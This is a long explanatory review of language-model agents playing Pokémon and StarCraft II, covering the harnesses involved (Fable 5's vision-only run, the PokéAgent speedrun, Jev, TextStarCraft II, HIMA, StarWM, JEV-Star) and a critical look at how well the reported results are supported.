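In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed an overlay to make sense of the screen, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

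Anthropic gave few details of its harness, so a blogger, qingze, built one and published the code. The program has about 800 lines, according to qingze's post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with a summary written by the model. Fable 5 beat the first gym leader after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This single run covered only the start of the game, but it supports Anthropic's claim that the model needs little help.

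The logs also show that Fable 5 knew part of the plot before reaching it in the game. On turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it should fetch Oak's Parcel from a shop in Viridian City. Neither the errand nor the city had come up in the game by then, and the model did not receive the parcel until turn 219. The prompt's instruction not to rely on its memory of Pokémon did not remove this knowledge.

qingze then tried the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, where the model seemed to remember only the general course of the story. In 763 turns, over three attempts, it never got past an early road, even though it understood the obstacle there and tried to find a way around it systematically. This suggests that memorized walkthroughs contributed a lot to the FireRed result. One failed run on a different game is weak evidence, though, since that particular road may simply be harder to cross.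 Gemini 3 Pro has finished Crystal with a fuller harness.

### The race to the first gym

The PokéAgent Challenge's speedrunning track was a race through 15 milestones at the start of Pokémon Emerald, ending with the defeat of the first gym leader. It is the best-controlled comparison so far because every entrant played the same part of the game under the same rules.

The game kept running while an agent was thinking, so agents lost time when they replied slowly. Agents saw the screen and received basic facts about their creatures, such as levels and hit points. The organizers did not reveal items, moves, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles.

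Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished the course. The table compares four of them with human players and the organizers' fastest language agent.

| Player | Method | Time (h:min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | – | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz (1st) | Scripts by a language model, then a trained network | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
| Average human | – | 1:22:05 |
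| Anthonys (3rd) | Language model with a route finder | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest (5th) | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a route finder and guidebook | 2:04:29 |
| Organizers' agent | Gemini 3 Flash with several helper agents | about 2:24:00 on average |

The best entry in which a language model made the decisions during play was only about seven minutes slower than the average human. Karten and colleagues call it a pure language-model approach, but it relied heavily on its harness, which read the walkable squares from the game's memory and calculated routes with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The harness also divided the course into seven phases, each with its own instructions, and detected when the player was stuck.

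Deepest gave its model less help with finding routes, because its route finder used only squares that the agent had already seen. But its guidebook told the model where to go at each milestone and which first creature to choose against the gym leader, and included pictures of the destinations. The agent needed 649 actions, the fewest of any finisher, compared with 1,608 for Heatz. But it took about 11.5 seconds per action and Heatz took 1.5, so it lost the race by a wide margin. Deepest would have looked much better if the game had paused between actions, as it did in the livestreams.

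Karten and colleagues also tested leading models without a harness, and the models completed practically none of the course. They wandered around, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. These tests are older than Fable 5, which shows that a model can now manage with very little help. But qingze's small harness still gave Fable 5 notes and summaries, because a long game does not fit into the model's input without them.

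General-purpose coding agents did better at first but lost coherence over thousands of decisions. The organizers tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are harnesses that let a model write and run software, and gave them tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding routes. The agents often misjudged how far they had got. Since they had a route finder, their main problem was maintaining a long plan and tracking their progress accurately.

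In the organizers' own harness, one agent wrote an overall plan and directed the others, another checked whether a goal was really complete, and a third looked for the cause when the player was stuck. When the researchers let the agent look things up in Pokémon wikis, it sometimes found contradictory advice or instructions for a different version of the game, and they turned wiki access off for the published results.

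With this harness held fixed, the choice of model still made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash took about two hours and 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between six hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, roughly three to nine times as long. The same models made almost no progress without a harness, and this harness can't play without a model. Because both are necessary, their contributions can't be split into percentages. An experiment can only measure the effect of changing one while the other stays the same.

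### The winner's method: from scripts to a trained network

Junik Bae, who entered as Heatz, used a language model to prepare for the race but not to choose moves during it. Bae calls the method scripted policy distillation. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and distillation means training a network to reproduce another program's behavior.

First, a language model divides the course into subgoals, such as leaving a building or reaching the next town. For each subgoal, it writes short code to check whether the player has succeeded.

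The language model then writes a script for each subgoal, a program that reads the game state and presses buttons. The script runs until its test succeeds or time runs out. If it fails, the language model reads the log and corrects either the script or the subgoal. To keep the log short, scripts record only a summary of their actions. They can also query a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, about what is on the screen. The language model was not given a route finder, but it wrote a shortest-path search into some of the scripts.

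Once all the scripts work, Bae trains neural networks to imitate their successful runs and then improves the networks with reinforcement learning. Like Metamon's critic, they estimate the future reward of each action, here written $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. After an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the standard method moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

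where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. A milestone's reward thus gradually raises the estimates for the actions that lead up to it.

This fails if the network never reaches the milestone, because it then gets no reward to learn from. Random button presses rarely complete a task hundreds of steps long, so Bae adds the scripts' successful runs to the training data. During practice, the program also takes the script's action 10% of the time at first, then less and less often until the network plays alone.

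The trained networks were faster than the scripts because they found shorter routes, avoided unnecessary battles and moved through menus more quickly. If a script walks to a town by a safe but roundabout path, the network starts with a working route that reinforcement learning can then shorten.

The Hamburg team finished second without a language model, so completing the course did not require the first stage. But the team had to design rewards for exploring, gaining levels, healing and other useful behavior, whereas Bae's method got its subgoals and first working solutions from the language model. The entries differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the 34-minute gap is due to the language model.

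Heatz trained new networks for this course, so it is not an example of planning by prompting. Its result supports using a language model's knowledge to set up a solution and leaving the fast, repeated decisions to a specialized program.

### What Jev decided in Pokémon Red

In September 2026, the developer Christian Mathiesen had TypeSafe's model Jev play Pokémon Red. Jev finished the game in under a week, according to *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026). The article's headline contrasts this with chatbots that had stalled for months.

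Jev is a model that answers questions with a choice or a score and can't write text. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) explains that a program sends it a description of a situation and a question with set answers. Jev usually replies within half a second and includes probabilities. According to its documentation, it can't count or do arithmetic.

A model like this leaves most of the work to other parts of the system:

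- The software has to read the player's position, team and surroundings from the game's memory and describe them to Jev. Finding a route means counting squares, so that is a job for ordinary code too.
- The goals were set in advance. Mathiesen, in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, writes that Jev only knew where to go next because it had a guide. (Mathiesen works at Frigade, which sells software that guides users through apps, and the page uses this remark to advertise it.)
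- Claude Opus 5, a language model, coached Jev through dead ends, according to Downing.
- Jev chose from the options that the software listed.

In a hypothetical turn, the guide gives the next gym as the goal, and two of the player's creatures are badly hurt. The software offers three options: enter the gym, heal at the Pokémon Center or train in the grass outside. Jev gives healing a probability of 70%, and the software walks the player to the Pokémon Center and presses the buttons. Jev's decision is sensible, but it required no knowledge of where the gym was, why it mattered or how to get there.

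The comparison with chatbots is therefore misleading. Jev had a guide, while Claude had to choose its own goals and keep track of them in its notes. Fable 5 knew much of the route from its training data but still had to find its way from screenshots. A language model also helped Jev where it got stuck, which is where Claude's runs had lost most of their time.

How to count Opus 5's contribution depends on how it coached Jev. If it gave advice during play, the two models played the game together. If it corrected the guide or the code between attempts, its role was closer to helping write the harness, much like that of the language model that wrote the scripts for Heatz.

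Jev's contribution could be measured by replacing Jev with a program that chooses at random from the same options, or one that follows a simple rule such as healing when half the team is hurt and otherwise pursuing the goal. If that program finished in about the same time, with the same guide and coaching, Jev's decisions would have added little. In a similar test in NetHack, a program with seven fixed rules came close to GPT-4's score.

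## TextStarCraft II: summarizing the game so that a slow model can keep up

Unlike a Pokémon battle, which waits for both players to choose, StarCraft II has no turns, so the opponent keeps building and attacking while a language model writes its answer. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem with Chain of Summarization, a prompting method that gets several actions from each reply. They tested it in TextStarCraft II, their own harness for the game. The final version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, added more models and some matches against people.

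### How StarCraft II works

In a standard match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player uses to make everything else. Some buildings produce soldiers, vehicles or aircraft, some unlock more advanced units, and others research upgrades. Each unit takes up supply, a population allowance that the player has to keep raising, up to a maximum of 200. A player who loses every building loses the match.

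Each player picks one of three races, which have different units and buildings. The Terrans are humans, the Protoss are aliens with advanced technology, and the Zerg are insect-like aliens that fight in swarms.

Much of the strategy lies in deciding what to spend minerals on first. A new worker costs minerals now but brings in more later, while a new soldier can fight at once. A player who trains only workers will lose to an early attack, but one who trains only soldiers will fall behind if their own early attack fails, because the opponent's larger economy will soon support a larger army.

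The right balance depends on what the opponent is doing, and most of that is hidden. Players see only the areas around their own units and buildings. The fog of war covers the rest of the map, so they have to send scouts to find out more. If a scout finds a Roach Warren, for example, the player knows that the opponent can produce Roaches, a Zerg ground unit, but not how many there will be or when they will attack.

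Players use "macro" to mean managing the economy, production and strategy, and "micro" to mean controlling individual units in battle, such as pulling a damaged unit out of a fight before it dies. They have to do both at once. A ten-minute game contains more than 13,000 steps of 45 milliseconds each, and a player takes thousands of actions.

StarCraft II's built-in AI is a scripted opponent with ten difficulty levels. Level 1 is Very Easy, level 5 is Harder, level 6 is Very Hard and level 7 is Elite. Levels 8 to 10 cheat, for instance by seeing through the fog of war or receiving extra resources.

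### AlphaStar, the trained player

Specialized networks had already reached a very high level in StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar. Its networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then improved through reinforcement learning.

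A network that practices only against its current self can keep cycling through the same strategies, because in StarCraft strategy A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. The researchers therefore trained 12 agents together in a league. Three were main agents, one for each race, and the other nine looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league also kept old copies of the agents as opponents, so a main agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would start losing to it again. Each agent used 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, which comes to about 46 chip-years for all 12.

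AlphaStar played under limits similar to a person's. It saw the map through a movable camera, could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and needed about 0.11 seconds to react to what it saw. On the game's official ladder, it reached Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues, with all three races. That put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

The version trained only to imitate people, without reinforcement learning, ranked above 84% of players. After extra training on games won by very strong players, it won 96% of its Protoss-versus-Protoss games against the level 7 built-in AI.

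AlphaStar played on the ladder under anonymous accounts, so, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, its results do not show how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. A preliminary version had won all ten games against two professionals, but it had looser limits on its actions and did not have to move a camera, and one of the professionals was not playing their usual race. The other professional later won a game against a prototype that used a camera.

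### What the model sees and controls

TextStarCraft II reads the game's internal data and lists it as text: resources, the agent's own units and buildings, work in progress, research, and any enemy units and buildings in view. One summary, from 15:27 into a game, lists 47 workers, 3,005 minerals, eight Void Rays (a Protoss aircraft) and 16 enemy Roaches. The model gets no image of the screen, so it has little information about where anything is.

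The model replies with commands such as training a worker, constructing a building, researching an upgrade, sending a scout or attacking the enemy base. Scripts handle everything else, including where new buildings go and which targets the units attack, so the model can start a battle but not direct it.

The experiments therefore test only macro. The scripts do work that the model would be far too slow to do, but winning also depends on how well they fight, so a good plan can fail because they lose a battle. Later systems divided the work differently. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gave models the complete set of actions, while *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined a model with behavior trees, a common way of scripting game characters, to play alongside a person.

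### Chain of Summarization

The harness lets the agent act about once every 0.18 seconds, so a 21-minute game has about 7,000 steps. Asking a language model for a new decision at each step would be slow and expensive, and most of the answers would be the same because little changes between steps.

Chain of Summarization asks the model once every $K$ steps instead. Each cycle has four stages:

1. The harness compresses each frame, meaning the text description of the game at one step, by dropping unimportant entries such as the many buildings the agent doesn't have. A language model can do this too, but the experiments mostly used fixed rules because they are faster.
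2. The model receives the last $K$ compressed frames and merges them into one overview.
3. In the same reply, it reasons in writing. It assesses both sides, works out the opponent's strategy, suggests improvements and ends with a list of $K$ actions.
4. The harness finds the actions in the reply, matching inexact names to the closest known command, and puts them in a queue. It then carries out one action per step while it collects the next $K$ frames.

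If $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$, the whole cycle is

$$(a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+K}) = E\Big(R\big(M(f(o_{t-K+1}),\dots,f(o_t))\big)\Big),$$

where $f$ compresses a frame, $M$ merges the frames, $R$ is the written reasoning and $E$ extracts the actions.

The method requires long replies. The standard version of GPT-3.5, which could handle about 4,000 tokens of input and output together, ran out of room after the analysis, before reaching the decisions, so Ma and colleagues had to use a version with four times the capacity.

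Here is an invented cycle with $K = 3$. More happens in it than really would in a second.

| Step | What the new frame adds | Action from the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 minerals, four Zealots (Protoss soldiers), no enemy in view | Train a worker |
| 2 | A scout sees a Roach Warren | Raise the supply limit |
| 3 | Six Roaches on their way | Train a worker |
| 4 | Roaches closer | Build a Shield Battery (a defensive building) |
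| 5 | Roaches at the base | Train a Stalker (a ranged unit) |
| 6 | Fighting begins | Train a Stalker |

The model wrote the reply containing the first three actions before it had any information about the Roaches. After step 3, it reads the first three frames, predicts an attack and orders a defense. The scout saw the Roach Warren at step 2, but the agent could not respond until step 4. It also can't react to the fighting at step 6 until the next reply.

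A larger $K$ saves more calls but makes the agent slower to react. Ma and colleagues report that the method reduced the calls in a 21-minute game from 7,000 to 700, so $K$ was about 10. A queue of ten actions lasts 1.8 seconds, which is short enough for most economic decisions. It would be too long for controlling units in battle, but the scripts handle that.

The model's slow replies are a bigger problem. The final version of the paper gives average delays per step of 2.3 seconds for GPT-4 and 1.2 seconds for GPT-3.5, about 13 and 7 times as long as the game allows. At GPT-3.5's speed, 7,000 steps would take more than two hours, so the game must have waited for the model in the tests against the built-in AI. In a game that didn't wait, GPT-4 would take about 23 seconds to complete a cycle of ten steps, and an enemy army could do a lot of damage before the agent first responded.

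The 2023 version reports that the 700 calls took seven hours in total and 1.66 seconds each, but 700 calls of that length would take only 19 minutes. By either timing, the method reduced the number of calls tenfold, but GPT-4 was still too slow for live play. Qwen 1.8B, a much smaller model, needed only 0.064 seconds per step and was the model later used against people.

It is also unclear how much the summaries improve the agent's decisions. Ma and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 could not plan strategically without them, but they compare only the number of calls and the time, not win rates. They acknowledge that the agent has no memory beyond the current cycle. If a scout sees an army that then moves back into the fog, the army soon disappears from the prompt, whereas a human player would remember it and prepare.

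### Wins against the built-in AI

In the main test, the agents played Protoss against the level 5 built-in AI, which played Zerg. Each model played 20 games. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results don't show what current models can do.

| Model | Method | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompting | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompting | 11 |
| Gemini Pro | Prompting | 5 |
| GLM-4 | Prompting | 4 |
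| Claude 2.1 | Prompting | 3 |
| Qwen 7B | Fine-tuned | 9 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Fine-tuned | 8 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fine-tuned | 1 |

A tenth model, Llama 2 70B, did not understand the task and produced no usable commands.

Nine of the ten models won at least one game against the level 5 AI, but only two won more than half. The abstract's claim that most of the models defeated this AI is therefore true only if a single win counts. With only 20 games, even GPT-4 Turbo may have been no better than its opponent. The other three prompted models were clearly worse than the built-in AI, since the 95% interval for the win rate of the best of them, Gemini Pro, runs from 11% to 47%.

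GPT-4's greater knowledge of the game didn't help it much. In a separate blind test, 30 experienced players rated the models' answers to questions about StarCraft II and ranked GPT-4 first. Yet it won only one more game than GPT-3.5. Ma and colleagues also watched recordings of its earlier games and found that it didn't play much better.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more. A simple prompt had GPT-3.5 give an overview, the stage of the game, each side's strategy and the most important information. A structured prompt also had it review its units, economy and technology and make suggestions in each area before deciding, and included a reminder to use a Protoss ability that speeds up production. The table shows the percentage of games won with each prompt.

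| Prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 88 | 67 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 50 | 8 |

The samples are small. In the 2023 version, the 50% win rate at level 5 came from 7 wins in 14 games. That version reported no wins in 12 games at level 6, while the 8% in the final version would be one win in 12. But the structured prompt did so much better at levels 3, 4 and 5 that luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

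This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the model's decisions matter, because the scripts were the same with both prompts and could not win at level 5 with the simple one. Ma and colleagues report that with the simple prompt, the agent trained workers and basic soldiers but did not research upgrades. The structured prompt works like a checklist written by people who know the game, so part of the improvement comes from their knowledge, but GPT-3.5 still had to turn the checklist into suitable orders.

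Prompting reached its limit quickly, however. GPT-3.5 lost almost every game at level 6, and GPT-4 could not beat that level either in limited testing. AlphaStar's imitation-only version won nearly all its games at level 7, though it controlled its own units and played against a different race.

### What the fine-tuned models copied

The fine-tuned models in the main table learned from GPT-3.5's games. Ma and colleagues trained them to produce its actions from the same summaries, leaving out the written reasoning to save computing power. In a further experiment with 100 games per version, they compared different selections of these games:

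- A model trained on all of GPT-3.5's games won 28 of 100 against level 5.
- A model trained only on its wins won 48.
- A model trained on the quarter of its wins in which it had made the best use of its supply won 54.

The last result is about the same as GPT-3.5's own 55% win rate in the main test. The fine-tuned models mostly used one strategy, building large numbers of Stalkers. Reaching this level therefore required neither written analysis during play nor a strategy that adapts to the opponent. GPT-3.5's wins at level 5 are weak evidence that it was planning well, because a simple routine would probably have won about as often.

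A program that followed a fixed list of orders using the same scripts would have tested this directly, as the seven-rule program did in NetHack.

### The Gold-level claim

The 2023 version reported that human experts considered the agent's play close to that of an average player with eight years of experience. The final version instead reports that fine-tuned models performed on par with Gold-level players in real-time matches. The agent played Protoss, and its four human opponents played Zerg.

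| Human opponent | Rating | Agent's wins in 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 5,918 | 0 |
| Grandmaster | 5,001 | 0 |
| Gold player | 2,556 | 5 |
| Beginner | – | 10 |

The claim rests on ten games against a single Gold player. The agent won five, which is compatible with a true win rate from 24% to 76% against that person, and other Gold players may have different strengths and weaknesses. The remaining matches add little evidence about the agent's level, since nearly any player between a beginner and a grandmaster would have similar results.

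Gold is the third-lowest of the seven leagues, so even a well-supported Gold rating would not be close to the top tenth of the ladder. A rough comparison with AlphaStar is possible, because Vinyals and colleagues give the formula that links ratings to results. A player with rating $r_1$ beats one with rating $r_2$ with probability of about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar's imitation-only version had an average rating of 3,699. If the agent were as strong as the Gold player, that version would beat it in about 98% of games. The ratings come from different servers and years, so this is only an approximation, but the gap is very large.

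The matches also provide little evidence about prompting, because the agent that played them was the fine-tuned Qwen 1.8B, which wrote no reasoning before acting. It had learned by imitation, as Junik Bae's networks for the Pokémon Emerald race did at first. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never played people in these tests and would have been too slow to do so live.

The result is still useful because a model that runs on a home computer with 4 GB of graphics memory played in real time and beat a beginner every time. Its fine-tuning took about 70 hours on two data-center graphics cards, very little compared with AlphaStar's 46 chip-years, although GPT-3.5's knowledge and the hand-written scripts also took work to produce.

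### Anticipating threats: the comparison with AlphaStar

Ma and colleagues accept that AlphaStar controls units better, but argue that their agent is better at anticipating threats and adapting its army. Their main evidence is two episodes. In the first, AlphaStar, playing Zerg, saw an Oracle, a Protoss aircraft used for raids, but did not build air defenses in time and suffered heavy losses. In the second, the language agent saw a Roach Warren five minutes into the game, wrote that an early Roach attack was possible, and ordered defensive buildings. A Shield Battery was ready just before the attack.

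The agent's reasoning here is correct and, because it is written out, easy to check. But the researchers picked the episodes and did not count how often either program prepared in time. The programs also faced very different opponents. AlphaStar was playing people in the Master league, the second highest, who try to attack where the defense is weak, while the language agent was playing the built-in AI.

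The examples of adapting the army have the same problem, and one contains a mistake. The 2023 version praises the agent for building Void Rays against Roaches and Hydralisks on the grounds that neither can attack aircraft, but Hydralisks can. The agent may not have been responding to the enemy anyway, since it built Void Rays in 80% of the 30 games the researchers analyzed. In the same games it never built four of the 18 Protoss combat and support units in their chart, and they describe its play as monotonous compared with that of professionals.

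Written reasoning also makes the agent's mistakes visible. About 15.5 minutes into one game, it had nearly 3,000 minerals and 4,900 gas unspent, and enough free supply for a much larger army. The model wrote that its economy was stable, with a good balance of minerals and gas. A strong player would have seen the stockpile as a sign of poor macro, because unspent resources don't help in battle.

To test the claim properly, researchers would have both programs play the same opponents and count how often each saw signs of an attack and built a suitable defense before it came. They would also need to count how often each built those defenses without any warning, because an agent that always builds Shield Batteries will sometimes have one ready for an attack it did not anticipate.

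## StarCraft II agents since 2025: separating planning from fast control

In TextStarCraft II, the larger models were too slow for live play and the agents had no lasting plan, and better prompts fixed neither problem. Since 2025, researchers have mostly responded by having a language model make or review the plan while trained networks, stored examples or a faster model supply the individual actions. In most of these systems, ordinary code still places the buildings and directs the fighting. The agents still usually play against the built-in AI.

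### HIMA: three trained advisers and a prompted planner

Many StarCraft buildings and units require another building first, and prompted agents often order things they can't make yet. Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, tried to avoid this with HIMA, an agent that learns build orders from professional players. Three small language models propose actions, and a larger one combines the proposals.

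To train the small models, the researchers cut recorded professional games into examples, about 40,000 for Protoss. Each example pairs a moment in a game with the player's actions over the next three minutes and an explanation of those actions that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The researchers sorted the examples into three groups by army makeup, such as mostly aircraft or mostly ground units, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2 1.5B on each group.

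The planner is GPT-4o-mini, which was not trained on the game. It is prompted to list where the three proposals agree and conflict, settle the conflicts using the advisers' reasons and the state of the battle, and merge the proposals into one plan. The plan has separate sections for urgent actions, actions for the next few minutes, and actions for the rest of the game. If more than ten enemy units come into view, the harness discards the plan and requests new proposals from the advisers.

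HIMA takes 22.5 seconds for each round of proposals and planning, but it runs only 11 rounds in a 20-minute game, which adds up to about four minutes of waiting. In games of the same length, Ahn and colleagues counted 636 calls for the TextStarCraft II agent, which took more than two hours in total.

Playing Protoss against Zerg, HIMA won 92% of its games at level 5, 82% at level 7, 68% at level 8 and 16% at level 10. With 50 games per level, the 95% interval at level 7 is 69% to 90%. HIMA also beat each of three earlier language agents 10–0. It was much weaker with the other races, winning only 4% of Terran-versus-Terran games at level 5. Ahn and colleagues suggest that Terran units need more precise control than the scripts provide, so the success of even a good plan depends on the scripts that control units in battle.

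Most of HIMA's strength seems to come from its trained advisers. A single 7B model trained on the professional games won 15% of its games at level 7 without a planner and 20% with one, a difference of one win because each version played 20 games. Three advisers with a planner won 82%, but they lost every game at level 7 when their training examples were sorted by opening strategy instead of by army. The planner may still be important for choosing among several advisers, since nobody tested the three without it. These results support imitating professionals more than planning by prompting.

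### StarWM-Agent: simulating an action before taking it

PokéChamp could look ahead because its harness included a simulator of Pokémon's rules. A StarCraft player can't run the real game forward the same way, because much of the enemy's position is hidden. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces StarWM, a language model trained to predict what the player will see five seconds after a given set of actions. Researchers call such a predictor a world model.

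StarWM-Agent uses the prediction once per decision. Qwen3, an open-weight language model, proposes an action, StarWM predicts the result, and Qwen3 then keeps or changes its proposal. In one example, Qwen3 proposed building a supply depot, which raises the supply limit. StarWM predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals, with 18 supply still unused. Qwen3 trained a worker instead.

StarWM is an 8B version of Qwen3, fine-tuned on about 50,000 examples from a scripted bot's games. The Qwen3 model that chooses the actions was not trained on the game, so the system is a prompted agent with a trained tool. The table shows the agent's wins in 20 Terran-versus-Terran games at each level, all on one map.

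| Agent | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B with StarWM | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B alone | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B with StarWM | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Over the three levels, the larger model's wins rose from 13 to 28 out of 60, which is very unlikely to be luck. The cause is less certain, because StarWM-Agent also gives Qwen3 a second reasoning step. In a separate test at level 7, the 8B model won no games when it answered once, one when it reviewed its own proposal, two when an untrained Qwen3 made the prediction, and four when StarWM made it. These numbers are too small to rank the versions.

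The agent's economy is easier to compare. The rate at which a full supply limit blocked production fell from 59% to 9% when the model reviewed its proposal, and to 6% with StarWM, so most of the improvement did not require a trained simulator.

StarWM is also much better at predicting the agent's own side than the enemy's. Its error for minerals was less than half that of an untrained Qwen3 32B, but it predicted enemy positions slightly worse than a rule that assumes nothing changes. Its predictions can show when the agent is about to run out of minerals, but they are not reliable for locating an army hidden in the fog.

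The agent can't yet play in real time. The 8B model took 11.6 seconds on average to make a decision, and Zhang and colleagues paused the game for each decision. Without the pause, the five-second forecast would be out of date before the agent could use it. Adding Chain of Summarization raised the 8B agent's wins at level 7 from four to seven out of 20, but each decision then took 15 seconds.

### EpicStar: remembering another player's victories

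Wu and Hu (2026) take a more pessimistic view in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*. They argue that a language model in a long game reacts to its latest observations and gradually drifts from its overall goal. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and first presented the work at a workshop in 2025, so the claim in the title is based on much older models than today's.

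Wu and Hu's agent, EpicStar, plays using a memory of past victories. In their tests, these victories came from a rule-based script rather than from EpicStar itself, although Wu and Hu describe the method as learning from experience. The script played 20 games at levels 6 and 7, and the researchers stored 4,592 moments from the five it won. Each entry contains the game time, the state and the script's action.

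During a game, the harness finds the three entries from the same point on the clock that are most similar to the current state. It normally repeats the action from the closest match. At intervals, it also shows the language model the current and recent states and a description of the remembered strategy, then queues the actions the model suggests. It uses a queued action only when the matching entry contains no action, so the game mostly follows the stored actions.

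With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar won 27 of 40 games at level 5 and 12 of 40 at level 6. With GPT-4 Turbo, it won 15 of 20 at level 5, while the same model with Chain of Summarization won 12 of 20. EpicStar used about a seventh as many tokens per game because it can reuse remembered actions without calling the model.

Wu and Hu then switched off the model's suggestions. In their published algorithm, the model can choose actions only through these suggestions, so this version comes close to replaying the script's moves. It won 24 of 40 games at level 5 and 7 of 40 at level 6. The full agent did better at both levels, but the differences could be due to chance.

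This is nearly the control experiment that TextStarCraft II lacked. Recorded orders alone won 60% of games at level 5, the same share as GPT-4 Turbo with Chain of Summarization. The comparison isn't exact, because the two agents played on different maps and Wu and Hu had changed some of the attack and defense code. Still, the result supports the suspicion that a fixed routine can do about as well as a prompted model at level 5.

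### Why Jev alone never built a second base

In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an agent from two models without training either on StarCraft II. The models are Jev, the option-picking model that played Pokémon Red, and GPT-6 Astra, which writes the plans.

The harness gives Jev a list of possible actions, such as training a soldier, starting a building, attacking or waiting, and Jev picks at most one per second. The game keeps running while Jev chooses.

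Jev first played without a planner, in one game against the level 2 AI. It eventually had 68 workers but stayed on its starting base, and the game ended without a winner at the 20-minute time limit. A second base would have increased its income, and even weak players normally build one.

The problem lay in how Jev's choices interacted with the list of options. Write $m_t$ for the agent's minerals at decision $t$ and $c(a)$ for the cost of action $a$. Leaving aside gas and other requirements, the harness offered only the actions in

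$$\mathcal{A}_t = \{a : c(a) \le m_t\}.$$

A Nexus, the main building of a Protoss base, costs 400 minerals, and it appeared on Jev's list of options only once Jev had that much. Jev therefore had to save by repeatedly turning down cheaper options, without seeing the one it was saving for. Its highest balance in 1,024 requests was 335 minerals, so it never had the chance to expand.

Jev waited in 78% of its decisions, but saving requires waiting many times in a row. Suppose the agent starts with nothing and earns 20 minerals between decisions, so it needs 20 waits to afford a Nexus. If it chose at random to wait 78% of the time, its chance of waiting all 20 times would be $0.78^{20}$, or about 0.7%. Real decisions aren't random or independent, but the calculation shows how a player can wait most of the time and still never save enough.

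### How GPT-6 makes Jev save

In the full version of JEV-Star, GPT-6 writes a new plan about once a minute of game time. The plan specifies worker and base targets, production priorities, resources to reserve, and whether the army should attack. Jev receives the plan, and the harness also uses it to change the list of options.

Suppose the plan reserves $r$ minerals for a second base. In simplified form, the harness then offers a lower-priority purchase only if

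$$c(a) \le m_t - r.$$

With $r = 400$, a soldier costing 100 minerals stays off the list until the agent has 500, while the Nexus appears at 400. Jev can no longer spend its savings on soldiers, so they accumulate until it can choose the Nexus. Urgent defenses and supply-limit increases can override the reservation, since an agent that kept saving during an attack might lose its base.

The log of a win at level 7 shows the steps from plan to construction. At 1:34, GPT-6's plan called for a second base at around 19 workers. At 2:56, the agent had 400 minerals, the Nexus appeared on the list, and Jev chose it in 0.39 seconds. The agent had 22 workers by then, so it expanded a little later than planned. Construction was under way at 3:05.

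Plans also keep the army from switching too quickly between attack and retreat. Without a planner, Jev ordered six attacks and seven retreats, and five of the attacks turned into retreats within two seconds. In the level 7 game, GPT-6 set the army to attack once it reached a supply of 44, to retreat only below 26, and to stay with either decision for at least 30 seconds. Because of the gap between the two thresholds, losing a few soldiers doesn't immediately cancel the attack. In the agent's four wins, no attack turned into a retreat within two seconds.

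This division of work also solves the speed problem. GPT-6 typically takes 28 seconds to write a plan, but Jev can keep acting on the previous plan in the meantime. Jev's median response time was 0.42 seconds, and 95% of its responses came within 0.53 seconds.

### Four wins and a loss

JEV-Star played five full games as Protoss against Zerg. The costs below are estimates based on the prices for both models in September 2026.

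| Level | Result | Length (min:s) | Cost of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Win | 13:28 | $4.52 |
| 6 | Win | 10:49 | $3.01 |
| 7 | Win | 12:48 | $2.83 |
| 7 | Win | 15:55 | $4.48 |
| 8 | Loss | 10:14 | $3.01 |

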